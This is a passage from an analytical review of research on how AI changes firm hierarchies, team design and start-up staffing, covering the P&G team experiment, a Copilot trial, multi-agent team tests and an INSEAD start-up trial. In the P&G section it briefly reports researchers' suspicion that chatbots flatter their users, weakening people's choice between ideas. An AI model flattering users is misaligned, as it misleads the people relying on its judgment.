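*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) makes the clearest prediction of fewer layers. It compares how cheaply a person and an AI system can do a given task, after accounting for risks such as errors and legal trouble. Under the paper's conditions, the best number of management layers with AI is never higher than without it.

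Human managers in this model quickly become more expensive as a firm adds layers. The top manager costs (1 + *r* × *D*)^*D* times as much as an ordinary worker, where *D* is the number of management layers and *r* measures how steeply costs rise. If *r* is 0.1, the top manager costs 2.2 times as much as a worker in a firm with three management layers, and 3.8 times as much in a firm with four. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the cost of AI rises no faster than this.

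But cheaper AI isn't enough to produce their result. They also assume that a firm with more layers than is best for a human-only firm can always remove one without raising its costs. This nearly amounts to assuming the answer, because it means that no firm with more layers can do better than one at the human-only optimum. They acknowledge that the condition doesn't follow from AI's cost advantage.

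Their model also leaves out the knowledge managers hold and the problems workers pass up to them. In Garicano's terms, it includes the cost of experts but not the questions they answer. In Xu and colleagues' model, firms temporarily need more experts because workers keep bringing them those questions.

Their other result is firmer because it follows from the same arithmetic as the dental software firm example. A firm that loses a layer but keeps as many workers needs wider spans. This doesn't show whether managers could cope with the extra direct reports.

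*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) takes a position in between. In its model, AI reduces the time managers spend on routine coordination, but some important decisions still need a person. If those decisions take up 2% of a manager's time for each worker, the span can approach but not exceed 50, however good AI becomes at the rest. Without this minimum, the span could grow without limit. The paper cites a sample of more than 3,100 public firms in which management layers fell after firms adopted AI. This fits both Banerjee and colleagues' prediction and the later stages of Xu and colleagues' model, and some of the firms may have been planning to cut layers anyway.

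### What a manager would have to measure

A manager could start by measuring the three terms in the span formula, using records from before and after the firm adopted AI. A support department's ticketing system may already show how many problems each person handles, how many they pass up and how long the answers take. The manager also needs to know which problems the AI took over, because the experts' workload will fall if workers used to pass those problems up but will hardly change if workers used to solve them alone.

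The need for checking is harder to measure, but it determines which of the two models that build on Garicano fits the firm better. The firm could have an expert review a random sample of finished AI work and count the mistakes that nobody had flagged. If there are almost none, because the AI stops and asks when it is stuck, Ide and Talamàs's model is the better guide. If there are many, Xu and colleagues' model is better, and the firm should record who does the checking and how long it takes, because checking by workers keeps more of them employed, whereas checking by experts uses up the time that limits the span of control.

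A firm can't tell from its payroll records whether a layer is redundant in Banerjee and colleagues' sense, because they show what the managers cost but not what would go wrong without them. To find out, the firm would have to remove the layer in one division, keep it in a similar one, and compare costs, delays and errors over a year or so.

Managers should also keep a diary of their time for a few weeks. If they spend most of it on hard problems, Garicano's formula is a reasonable guide to how many people they can support. If they spend it passing messages between departments, the formula could be badly wrong, and Dorsey and Botha's argument becomes more relevant. The time they spend on decisions that only a person can make gives a rough upper limit on how many people they can manage.

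A firm would have to repeat all this as AI improves. In Xu and colleagues' model, the same firm can need a narrower span at one level of AI capability and a wider one at the next, so measurements made with last year's AI could lead the firm to change its span in the wrong direction.

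## Experiments on teams: Procter and Gamble staff and groups of AI agents

Teams are easier to experiment on than whole hierarchies because a firm can put people together for a day without changing anybody's job. Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer goods company, did this between May and July 2024.

### One person with AI, or two without

New product ideas at P&G usually start in very small teams that combine commercial staff with people from research and development (R&D). Senior managers told the researchers that it was hard to get both groups into the same meeting, and that cultural differences between the two departments made it harder to work together. The managers wanted to know whether AI could reduce these problems.

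Lakhani and his co-authors, who include Mollick, randomly assigned 791 employees to four arrangements. Some people worked alone, and others in a pair of one commercial and one R&D specialist. Half of the arrangements included AI. (The 2025 working paper has 776 people, because it left out 15 who hadn't completed the surveys.)

Everyone spent a day online working on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. They wrote down five ideas for a product, its packaging, or how to promote or display it, then picked one and developed it into a proposal. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4, or GPT-4o in July, and people who had it got an hour of training first. Experts in business and technology scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how.

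The table compares each arrangement with one person working without AI. It shows quality and emotions in standard deviations, which measure how widely results varied among people who worked alone without AI.

| Arrangement | Quality | Time spent | Chance of a top-10% proposal | Rise in positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | baseline | baseline | 5.8% | baseline |
| Two people, no AI | +0.24 | about the same | 9.5% | +0.27 |
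| One person with AI | +0.37 | −16.4% | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | −12.7% | 15.0% | +0.64 |

A person with AI did at least about as well as a pair without it. A gain of 0.37 means the typical proposal from a person with AI would beat roughly 64% of those from people who worked alone without it. Based on the times in the 2025 working paper by Lakhani and his co-authors, one person with AI needed only a little over 40% of the working hours of a pair without it, since a pair uses two people's time.

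AI also more than doubled the length of the proposals, so the experts may have given them higher scores for being long and polished. But among people without AI, longer proposals didn't get better scores. People with AI also had better ideas at the start, when they had only listed five and not yet written any up.

### Is the second person worth having?

With AI, pairs scored 0.39 and people working alone scored 0.37, but the experiment was too small to show that a second person adds almost nothing. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the second person's contribution anywhere between −0.20 and +0.24, and at the top of that range a colleague adds as much with AI as without it.

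Lakhani and his co-authors estimate that about 60% of AI's benefit to people working alone came from replacing a colleague's contribution. They base this on AI raising individuals' scores by 0.37 but pairs' scores by only about 0.15. They call the estimate indicative, but it may be weaker than that, because by the same rough calculation the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

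The best argument for keeping pairs is that pairs with AI produced a top-10% proposal about 15% of the time, nearly three times as often as people working alone without it. P&G cared most about these proposals, since a few excellent ideas can be worth more than many decent ones. However, if the two people work separately with AI, the firm gets two proposals. If each person has a 7.7% chance of a top-10% proposal, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%. That is almost the same as for the pair, and the firm also has an extra proposal.

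This comparison makes the split pair look slightly better than it should. It assumes that the two proposals succeed or fail independently, but proposals written with AI resembled one another more than those written without it. Somebody also has to recognise the better proposal. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. The researchers suspect that chatbots flatter their users, or that people don't think as hard about ideas they didn't come up with. So a firm that breaks up its pairs may need to work harder at choosing between proposals.

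### Specialists who stopped sounding like specialists

Without AI, R&D staff working alone mostly proposed technical solutions and commercial staff working alone mostly proposed commercial ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI. Pairs without AI tended to produce proposals that were either clearly technical or clearly commercial, probably because one partner dominated. Pairs with AI produced more of a mixture.

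AI also helped people who rarely worked on new products. Working alone with AI, they scored 0.32 above the baseline, about the same as pairs without AI in which at least one person did this work regularly. This matters for structure because firms often build teams to get access to other people's knowledge. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), based on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, describes firms using AI to summarise what several experts might say so that one person can take on the project.

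But the P&G evaluators' scores for how technical each proposal was are weak evidence of whether the technology would work. The evaluators also rated how feasible the proposals were, and those ratings did not differ significantly between the four arrangements.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone. Consultants with ChatGPT did better than those without it, but not as well as data scientists. Afterwards, without the tool, those who had used it answered technical questions no better than those who hadn't. A firm that uses AI to let generalists do specialist work may therefore still need some specialists to check that work, and using AI probably won't by itself teach the generalists to do the checking.

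### What P&G could conclude about its teams

People with AI also reported a bigger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement than people without it, and less anxiety and frustration. This suggests that working alone with AI need not be miserable. But the participants had signed up as part of a company programme to learn about AI, and the experiment lasted only one day, so we can't tell from it how they would feel after a year without a human partner.

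The results support P&G trying out individuals working with AI on first drafts of product ideas, especially when a meeting between departments would take weeks to arrange. They don't support halving the size of its teams, because the experiment ended with a written proposal, before anyone had to make or sell the product. A commercial specialist who writes a balanced proposal alone will still need R&D later, and R&D staff who had no part in the idea may be slower to support it. The pairs were also mostly strangers working remotely, so they lacked the shared habits that make an established team worth keeping.

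There were no managers in the experiment either, and nobody had to set priorities between projects or settle a dispute. Garicano's formula for the span of control depends on how many problems workers pass up to experts, which the experiment didn't measure. P&G gave money to Harvard Business School, where some of the researchers work, and had paid Lakhani as a consultant. The random assignment and blind scoring make these ties less worrying than they would be in a set of interviews.

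### What office workers changed on their own

A one-day workshop can't show whether AI changes how colleagues work together over months. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger and longer trial. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms randomly gave about half of 7,137 office workers access to Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. The researchers followed each worker for about six months using the software's records, which showed how long people spent on different activities but not what they wrote.

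Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of nearly 12. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many conversations as before and gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email.

They did not spend less time in meetings. Regular users spent an estimated 11 minutes or so more a week, a difference that could easily be chance, and recurring meetings took up as much time as before. Yet people used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else, mostly for tasks such as summaries, so they presumably found it useful there. The only visible change was that workers with access were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do without asking anybody.

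Dillon and colleagues think that coordination explains the difference. People can change how they handle their own inbox, but they need their colleagues' agreement to shorten or cancel a meeting. The same team had suggested another possibility in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which is that summaries make meetings more useful, so people may move more work into them, such as brainstorming. But the mix of meetings should then have changed, and it hardly did.

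Shared documents are a partial exception. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues in about nine days on average, down from 12, while documents they wrote alone took as long as before. But they didn't become the main author of more documents, so the work didn't shift between people.

The trial was a poor test of what happens when a whole team gets AI. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the typical participant had one close colleague with access. Meetings did not change in teams with more users either, but on average only 37% of close colleagues in those teams had Copilot. The trial also did not require any firm to redesign anything. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but Microsoft had little reason to invent a disappointing result about meetings.

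A worker's firm predicted Copilot use much better than their industry did. At one firm, workers with access used it in 6% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. Dillon and colleagues couldn't determine why, but training and management are obvious candidates. Giving people a new tool changed the parts of the job that they controlled themselves but left the arrangements between them as they were, much as some factories bought electric motors and kept their line shafts.

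### Teams made of AI agents

Researchers can't easily reorganise the same people five times and compare the results, but they can do this with AI agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks to agents arranged in five ways:

- **single:** one agent does everything
- **independent:** several agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without checking them
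- **centralised:** a coordinating agent divides the work, checks the results and combines them
- **decentralised:** all the agents exchange messages and try to agree
- **hybrid:** a coordinator is in charge, but the others can also message one another

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The equal budget matters because a team of agents usually gets more computing than a single agent, and could do better for that reason alone.

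| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with independent agents | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | about 0 |
| Everyday office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

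The changes are relative, so a rise of 81% in financial analysis means that the success rate went from 35% to 63%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can work out the effect on operations. They can work at the same time, and the coordinator combines their findings. A single agent has to do these tasks in sequence and tends to stop before it has looked widely enough.

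In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished in three steps. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the only necessary work. Because the computing budget was fixed, the team's messages used up computing that the single agent could spend on the task.

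Most of the gain on the financial tasks came from dividing the work rather than from hierarchy. Agents that never exchanged messages did 57% better than a single agent, decentralised teams with no boss did 75% better, and centralised teams with a coordinator did 81% better. Decentralised teams beat centralised ones at office tasks and at finding information on the web.

A coordinator is useful mainly for catching mistakes. Single agents lost track of earlier information in about 16% to 25% of cases, compared with about 8% for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues also reported that independent agents multiply errors by 17 and centralised ones by about four, but those figures are estimates of wasted work based on the agents' transcripts. The teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

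Averaged across all the tests, most arrangements performed about equally well. Single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, decentralised teams 47.7%, centralised teams 46.3% and hybrids 45.2%. Only independent agents were clearly worse, at 37%. Teams also needed far more steps than single agents, nearly four times as many for centralised teams and about six times as many for hybrids. The hybrids mostly combined the drawbacks of hierarchy and decentralisation, and misunderstandings between agents were much more common in them than in centralised teams. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025), a survey of earlier research, had called hybrids a promising way to combine the strengths of both.

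Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a team is unlikely to help if a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, since there is less left to improve, but the evidence for the 45% figure is thin. Agents doing office tasks were well above that threshold and still gained about 6% from a decentralised team. The threshold also depends on a term in the statistical model that was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for having only six kinds of task. They added two of the six, software repair and typed commands, in 2026. With the original four, they had found that the burden of coordination grew with the number of tools a task required, but that result was no longer significant with all six.

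### How much of this applies to people

These are the only experiments in this section that change a structure and hold everything else fixed. The same coordinator nearly doubled success in finance but halved it in Minecraft, which supports the claim that no single template fits all work. The experiments also bear on whether the best structure changes as AI improves. Kim and colleagues report that the arrangements ranked in much the same order on newer models. But if the 45% rule is roughly right, better models will make teams of agents unnecessary for more tasks.

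Firms have to organise people who know different things. P&G, for example, pairs a commercial specialist with an R&D specialist because neither knows the other's job. But the agents in a team were usually copies of the same model with access to the same information, apart from their instructions, so teaming them up offered little beyond parallel work and checking. Firms also have to manage people who get bored, want promotion and remember who let them down.

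The question of how to divide work probably carries over best. A manager can ask whether the parts of a project can go ahead separately or whether each depends on the one before. If a tax return passes between clerks who each have to reread the whole file, giving it to one person with AI may save more than the firm loses in specialisation. An audit of ten subsidiaries may still suit ten people, with someone to compare their findings. This advice is old, and AI is unlikely to have made it wrong.

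In one smaller result, on web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams with strong models as workers and a weak one as coordinator did better than teams with the reverse. This runs against the models built on Garicano's work, which put the most knowledgeable people at the top, but the two kinds of boss have little in common. The coordinator hands out tasks and combines answers, while Garicano's experts solve the problems that workers can't.

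The fixed budget also limits how far the results apply to very large groups. Kim and colleagues warn that with more than three or four agents, each has too little computing left to reason well. OpenAI's group of thousands of agents, which proved a famous mathematical result, had no such shortage. A firm that can afford to waste most of its agents' work might sensibly choose an arrangement that performs badly in these tests.

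### Mollick's case against the older studies

Mollick thinks much of this research is already out of date. In April 2026 he wrote of a "genuine discontinuity in AI ability", which he attributed to "the rise of practical agentic systems". gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick* (2026) also quotes him as saying that researchers had begun to understand the effect of chatbots but had "no real data on agents". His argument also applies to the P&G experiment, which he helped to run.

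He gives an example of the difference in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026). With a chatbot, he would have had to guide the AI through every step of making a set of charts. With an agent, he wrote a couple of sentences and it did the research, design and citations in minutes, and corrected his arithmetic. The P&G staff worked in the older way, typing requests into a chat window, and many of them kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their proposals.

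So the effect sizes are probably out of date. The findings that AI improves a proposal by 0.37 standard deviations and saves 16% of the time are not a sound basis for planning a team in December 2026. Lakhani and his co-authors say readers should treat their estimates as a guide to the direction of the effects.

The result on meetings should hold for longer, because it depends less on what AI can do. An agent that writes better summaries still can't make eight colleagues agree to cancel their Monday call. Mollick makes a similar point in November 2026, when he calls AI a "single-player technology" and says that a company whose 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI just has 10,000 private accounts. Dillon and colleagues found something close to this two years earlier, with a much weaker tool. Agents could still reduce meetings if they let one person finish a project that used to need eight.

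The effect of agents on the P&G result for pairs is harder to predict. They might make the second person less useful, because one person with agents can now research, test and build as well as write. But if agents produce fifty decent proposals in an afternoon, most of the remaining work is choosing between them, and people with AI did worse at choosing. In that case I expect a colleague who disagrees with you to become more valuable, though the experiment can't show whether this is true.

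Better evidence on agents is arriving, but little of it isolates the effect of structure. *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews by Anthropic's economists with people at 58 firms that use the company's model, Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic sells Claude, and the interviews have no comparison group. Mollick reports from conversations with executives that almost every company has a few teams of two or three people that have become ten to a hundred times more productive. If that is even roughly true, the gains are far larger than any measured at P&G. But executives notice their most spectacular teams, and they may be comparing them with badly run projects.

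A firm could repeat the P&G design with today's agents, but only a big one would learn much from it. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, it would need about 115 proposals from each of two groups. A firm of 60 people, with 30 in each group, could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. If agents have made the effect as large as Mollick believes, 60 people would be enough. If they haven't, small firms will have to rely on other people's experiments, which take time to publish. P&G's staff did their day's work in the summer of 2024, and by the time the final version of the paper appeared in 2026, the AI they had used was several generations old.

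## A randomised trial with 515 start-ups

The experiments at P&G and with Copilot measured proposals and working hours, but owners care more about customers and revenue. Kim, Kim and Koning measured both in an autumn 2025 trial, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). They randomly divided 515 start-ups into two groups and gave both the same AI tools and technical training, but showed only one group how other firms had reorganised around AI. That group ended up with 1.9 times the revenue of the other.

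### Why a faster task may not make a faster firm

Suppose the dental software firm releases new features in three stages. Each week its engineers can write ten features, its testers can check six, and its trainers can introduce four to the clinics, so the firm delivers four. If AI triples the engineers' output to 30, the firm still delivers four, and the rest pile up. If AI instead triples the number the trainers can introduce to 12, the firm delivers six, 50% more than before, because the testers are now the bottleneck.

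A faster step helps a little more when the same person does every step in turn. In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, the usability specialist Nielsen gives the example of a job with ten equally long steps, where doubling the speed of one cuts the total time by only 5%.

The firm could also move some engineers into testing and training, which would change its division of work. But somebody first has to notice the bottleneck, and the engineers, who see mostly code, will probably ask AI to help with code. Kim, Kim and Koning call this the mapping problem. They theorise that people look for uses of AI close to what they already do, so a firm can have excellent tools and still miss the best uses for them.

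Narrow use is common. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Some of them may have looked everywhere and found only a few uses worth having, so the survey can't show that they searched badly, and researchers needed an experiment to test that.

### What the two groups learned

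The start-ups took part in the AI Founder Sprint, an online accelerator (a short programme that trains founders and introduces them to investors) run by the business school INSEAD. They came from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, and the median team had four people. *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau's detailed summary of the paper, reports that just over half of the start-ups had launched a product and about a third had revenue.

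A computer assigned 255 firms to the treated group and 260 to the control group, after sorting them by continent, progress so far and existing use of AI. Every firm received about $25,000 in credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, three hours of technical training a week, and the chance to pitch to investors. Differences in access to tools or technical training therefore shouldn't explain the results.

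The groups attended different one-hour workshops each week. Control founders learned standard methods for describing their ideal customer and testing a business idea. Treated founders studied firms that had rebuilt their work around AI, using diagrams of each process before and after the change. They could also attend extra talks by the founders of such firms. The researchers checked attendance against video-call records to keep control founders out of the treatment group's sessions.

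One of the examples was Gamma, which makes software for creating presentations. In a conventional software firm, a product manager collects feedback and writes a specification, a designer draws the feature, an engineer builds it and a tester checks it. At Gamma, AI finds patterns in how customers use the product and generates new versions, so one product manager can keep releasing features without handing them from one specialist to the next. This created the new job of writing tests that show whether the AI's versions are better.

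Another was FazeShift, which collects payments that businesses are owed. A clerk usually does this in eight steps, which include copying figures from a spreadsheet into accounting software, looking for the payment on the bank's website and emailing the customer. A writing assistant would speed up only the email. FazeShift had AI do all eight steps, with people handling only the cases it flagged.

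The participants then made changes of their own. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a start-up that used AI for three linked steps in preparing bids: classifying the work, checking that the bid complied with the rules and setting a price. It hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers during the programme. A field-services start-up replaced the work of a dispatcher, a scheduler, a bookkeeper and collections staff with a series of AI modules.

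### Ten weeks of results

Accounts of the trial give its length as eight weeks, ten weeks or three months. *INSEAD AI Founder Sprint 2025 for Early-stage Founders* (Ogar, 2025), the call for applications published that July, promised an eight-week programme, with five to seven hours a week for the first two weeks and two to three for the other six. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the plan registered as the trial began, also describes an eight-week programme, with the special workshops running from 9 September to 17 October. Buteau describes a three-month accelerator with a ten-week window for the experiment. Most likely, the teaching took about eight weeks, "three months" loosely describes the whole event, and the researchers collected results over ten weeks, so the results are best read as covering that period.

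| Outcome | Control group | Treated group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses found per firm | 6.1 | 8.8 | +44% |
| Tasks completed per firm | about 19 | about 21 | +12% |
| Firms with paying customers | about 61% | about 72% | +18% |
| Revenue | baseline | 1.9 times baseline | +90% |
| Outside capital that founders wanted | about $560,000 | about $340,000 | −39.5% |
| Demand for labour | baseline | about the same | none |

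The figures marked "about" for each group are worked back from the published differences, so they are approximate.

The extra tasks were nearly all internal, such as building products and financial models. Treated firms did no more customer interviews or investor pitches than control firms. Both groups used AI about as much for research and writing, and the treated firms' additional use was mainly in product development, strategy and automating whole processes.

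The margin of error is wide even for the simpler outcomes. By a rough calculation from the group sizes alone, the rise of 11 percentage points in the share of firms with paying customers could plausibly be anything from 3 to 19. Treated firms were also 4.7 points more likely to launch a product, but by the same calculation that difference could be due to chance. Adjusting for each firm's progress before the trial would narrow both margins.

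The effect on revenue is harder to estimate because revenue varies so much among start-ups. If its standard deviation was three times the average in each group, a simple comparison of averages that gave a ratio of 1.9 would be compatible with a true ratio from about 1.1 to 3.2. If the standard deviation was four times the average, the range would include no effect. These figures are illustrations, and a careful analysis can give a more precise estimate, but a trial of this size can't be as exact as "nearly double" suggests.

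The registered plan also affects how much weight the revenue figure deserves. The researchers named three primary outcomes in advance: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the firm was still operating six months after the Sprint. Revenue and the demand for capital and labour were secondary outcomes. The researchers had planned to measure these too, rather than choosing them afterwards, but measuring many outcomes gives more chances of finding a large effect. The paper came out in March 2026, less than six months after the Sprint, so it couldn't include survival results.

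The plan lists 585 enrolled firms, while the paper analyses 515. Buteau gives a dropout rate of 1.6%, presumably counted from some point after enrolment. The final groups were almost equal in size, so there is no obvious sign that the workshops made founders in one group more likely to drop out.

### Who earned the extra revenue

The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the average gain doesn't mean that a founder who copies the treated group can expect to double revenue. For example, if nine of ten control firms earn $1,000 and the tenth earns $11,000, their average is $2,000. If nine of ten treated firms also earn $1,000 but the tenth earns $29,000, their average is $3,800, which is 1.9 times as much even though nine of the ten firms gained nothing. The real results were less extreme.

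The typical firm in each group may have had no revenue. The blogger thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, points to a chart in the paper showing that 48.1% of control firms and 46.6% of treated firms had revenue. If the chart shows the end of the programme, treated firms were no more likely to have revenue, so the revenue gain came entirely from firms that earned more. Some firms with "paying customers" would also have had no revenue yet, perhaps because the customers had signed up but not paid.

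The top tenth of the treated group is only about 26 firms. If a few of them would have done well anyway, the average could change a lot. The registered plan mentions capping extreme financial figures at the 90th and 95th percentiles, which would stop one lucky firm from producing the whole result but would help less if a dozen firms were lucky.

The effects were no larger for firms that had made more progress at the start or for founders with technical backgrounds. In an earlier trial, Koning and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports no significant average effect in that trial, but a gain of perhaps 15% or more for businesses that were already doing well. In EO's interview *How Top 1% AI-Native Organizations Actually Make Money*, Koning puts the loss for struggling businesses at 10%. Kenyan owners could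 therefore have predicted from past profits whether they would gain or lose, but founders in the start-up trial had no such way to tell in advance whether they would be among the big winners.

An investor with shares in 50 start-ups gains a lot from a method that makes a few of them much bigger. A founder has only one firm, so the modest rise in the chance of winning customers is a better guide to what the method is worth to them.

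### What the founders said about themselves

Much of the data came from the founders' weekly reports. The treated founders had spent an hour each week being told to look for more uses of AI, and then had to report their uses to the people who ran the programme. They may have found more uses, or taken more care to write them down.

thinkingaides argues that some of the uses were trivial. One example in the paper is a founder who used AI to help draft answers to an accelerator application, which has nothing to do with how the firm produces anything. The blogger, who wrote the post with help from several AI models, also objects to a category called "Product and Strategy Design". It combines AI features sold to customers, AI used for internal planning, and products that couldn't exist without AI.

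The researchers don't appear to have replied publicly, but their method addresses part of the criticism. Two people independently checked whether each entry was a genuine use of AI and whether the firm had reported it before, and a third settled disagreements. They counted "Claude for coding" and "Claude for vibecoding", reported two weeks apart, as one use. Trivial entries probably inflated the count in the control group too, since founders there had the same tools. So I doubt they explain the whole difference of 2.7 uses, and they can't explain the difference in revenue. The muddled category is a more serious problem, because it makes it hard to tell what the treated firms did differently.

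The figures for capital and labour are usually read with too little caution. The registered plan defines demand for capital by how much investment founders expected to seek, and demand for labour by the skills they expected to advertise for, not by money raised or people employed. One of the case studies, on the software-testing firm Ranger, showed a founder putting off seeking venture capital by selling a service first and automating it later. Founders who had just studied that example might well say they wanted to raise less, even if their costs were the same. A survey of hiring plans also can't show that the same staff accomplished more and nobody lost a job, which is how Nielsen interprets the labour result. *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper by two of the same researchers, uses records of actual staff rather than hiring plans.

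Nobody measured the quality of the work either. thinkingaides worries about a start-up that used an AI agent as its clinical affairs specialist to plan medical trials, apparently without an expert to check the plans. Connecting the steps of a process removes delays, but it also removes people who might have caught a mistake. As in the cotton mills, one bad step can undo the benefit of several good ones. The ten-week study may have been too short to reveal such harm, since a misread medical regulation might take a year to cause trouble.

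### The researchers assigned examples, not structures

The workshops probably caused the difference in revenue, but the trial can't show which structure was responsible, because each treated firm decided for itself how to use the examples. One might have cancelled a plan to hire engineers, while another kept its team and tested three prototypes at once. The 1.9 is an average across all treated firms. To compare structures, the researchers would have had to assign some firms to work like Gamma, with one product manager and no handovers, and others to keep a conventional product team.

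The gains might have come from changes to the start-ups' products rather than from reorganisation, because the workshops also encouraged founders to put AI into what they sold. Koning tells EO that doing this is the key to Gamma's success, since the AI serves customers directly and the firm can grow without hiring thousands of designers. A start-up could earn more from such a feature without changing how its founders divide the work.

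Buteau reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This is mostly the main result in another form, since 2.7 extra uses at 26% each compound to about 1.9 times the revenue, so it adds little evidence that the reorganising raised revenue. The estimate also assumes that the examples helped only by increasing the number of uses. If they also persuaded a founder to start charging customers earlier, as Ranger did, the estimate counts the resulting revenue as an effect of AI.

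The control workshops also complicate the comparison, because general training can itself change what happens to a start-up. Bailey, Fehder and colleagues (2024) randomly gave short, intensive business training to some of 553 science and technology start-ups. Those that got it were more likely to shut down, but the survivors were more likely to raise money and employed more people. Kim, Kim and Koning compared two kinds of training, so their trial doesn't show what happens without any. If the control workshops made founders more cautious, they could have held back revenue and made the AI examples look more effective than they were. The two groups did equal numbers of customer interviews, which suggests that any such effect wasn't large.

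The trial does support searching widely and learning from other firms along the way. The examples took only an hour a week, and they seem to have helped firms that already had good tools and training. French mill owners also did better when they were close to a successful mill, but they could eventually copy a standard building, while these founders had only a handful of quite different stories to draw on. The trial doesn't refute the claim that no template exists, because its results combine firms that copied an example closely with firms that took only a general idea from it.

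Hyunjin Kim described the trial in much the same way in a post quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Startups that solved AI mapping problem generated 1.9x higher revenue, study finds*, writing that "best practices are still emerging" and that examples can prompt firms to experiment. This is close to Mollick's advice to search before settling on a structure, and the trial is the best evidence so far that such advice works.

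### Firms with more than four people

The trial can't show how many layers a larger firm needs or how many people each manager should oversee, because a team of four has no middle managers and hardly any departments. Founders of a team that small can agree on a new way of working quickly, and most of what they change is their own job or one they haven't yet filled. The founders in the trial had also applied to join a programme for AI start-ups, so few of them needed persuading.

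Larger firms also face obstacles that these founders didn't. In the Wharton interviews with game studios, *Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026) found that studios began by automating the easy tasks and struggled once the work became more complicated. Wharton Generative AI Labs reports that progress stalled when firms tried to draw out employees' unwritten knowledge, and when employees resisted. Only three of the 20 studios had small teams of generalists organised around AI, and all three were AI-native. A manager at one of the other 17 might know exactly where AI would help and still be unable to reorganise around it.

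An established company could test the idea by giving half of its regional offices a weekly hour of before-and-after examples and the other half ordinary management training, then comparing how long orders take and how many contain errors. With a dozen offices, it would detect only a large effect. But the trial would also require the company to map its process from order to payment and measure how much each stage can handle, which might be enough to show that it has been buying AI for the wrong department.

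## How AI-native start-ups are staffed

*AI-Native Firms*, a June 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the start-up trial, examines the staff records of thousands of young companies. It finds that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable start-ups and have flatter hierarchies, yet investors value them about as highly. This smaller, flatter organisation is the closest thing so far to a common structure for AI-native firms. Whether other firms can copy it depends largely on why these start-ups have fewer employees.

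### Which firms count as AI-native

The main sample consists of start-ups that went through Y Combinator, a Californian accelerator, between winter 2020 and autumn 2024. Antoine Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, a detailed summary of the paper, reports that 990 of the 2,891 firms had publicly tagged themselves as AI companies. The other 1,901 formed the comparison group.

Founders can add an AI tag just to impress investors, so Kim and Koning also studied American start-ups that had closed their first funding round between 2020 and 2024, using PitchBook, a database of private investments. They used a statistical model to estimate, from each firm's description of itself, how likely it was to be an AI firm. Given one AI firm and one other firm chosen at random, the model scores the AI firm higher about 81% of the time. That is accurate enough for comparing averages, but it puts many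 individual firms in the wrong group.

Kim and Koning used staff records for January 2025 from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from public LinkedIn profiles. They found records for 77% of the Y Combinator firms. A LinkedIn profile gives a person's job title but not their boss, so the researchers couldn't count layers directly. Instead, they counted how many of seven seniority levels each firm had.

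According to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the average AI start-up from Y Combinator had about 13 staff and the average non-AI one had 42, a gap of almost 70%. Comparing firms within the same industry and founding cohort, such as health start-ups from 2022, reduces the gap to 25%, and in the PitchBook sample it is only 12%.

### What the percentages mean for a firm of 40

Most of the findings are shares of staff, and the AI-native firms also have fewer staff. If a conventional start-up has 40 employees, its AI-native counterpart has 30. The table shows roughly what roles they would hold. The starting shares of engineers and entry-level workers are calculated from the published differences, and the 20% for managers is an assumption.

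| Group | Conventional firm of 40 | AI-native firm of 30 | Change in share | Change in number |
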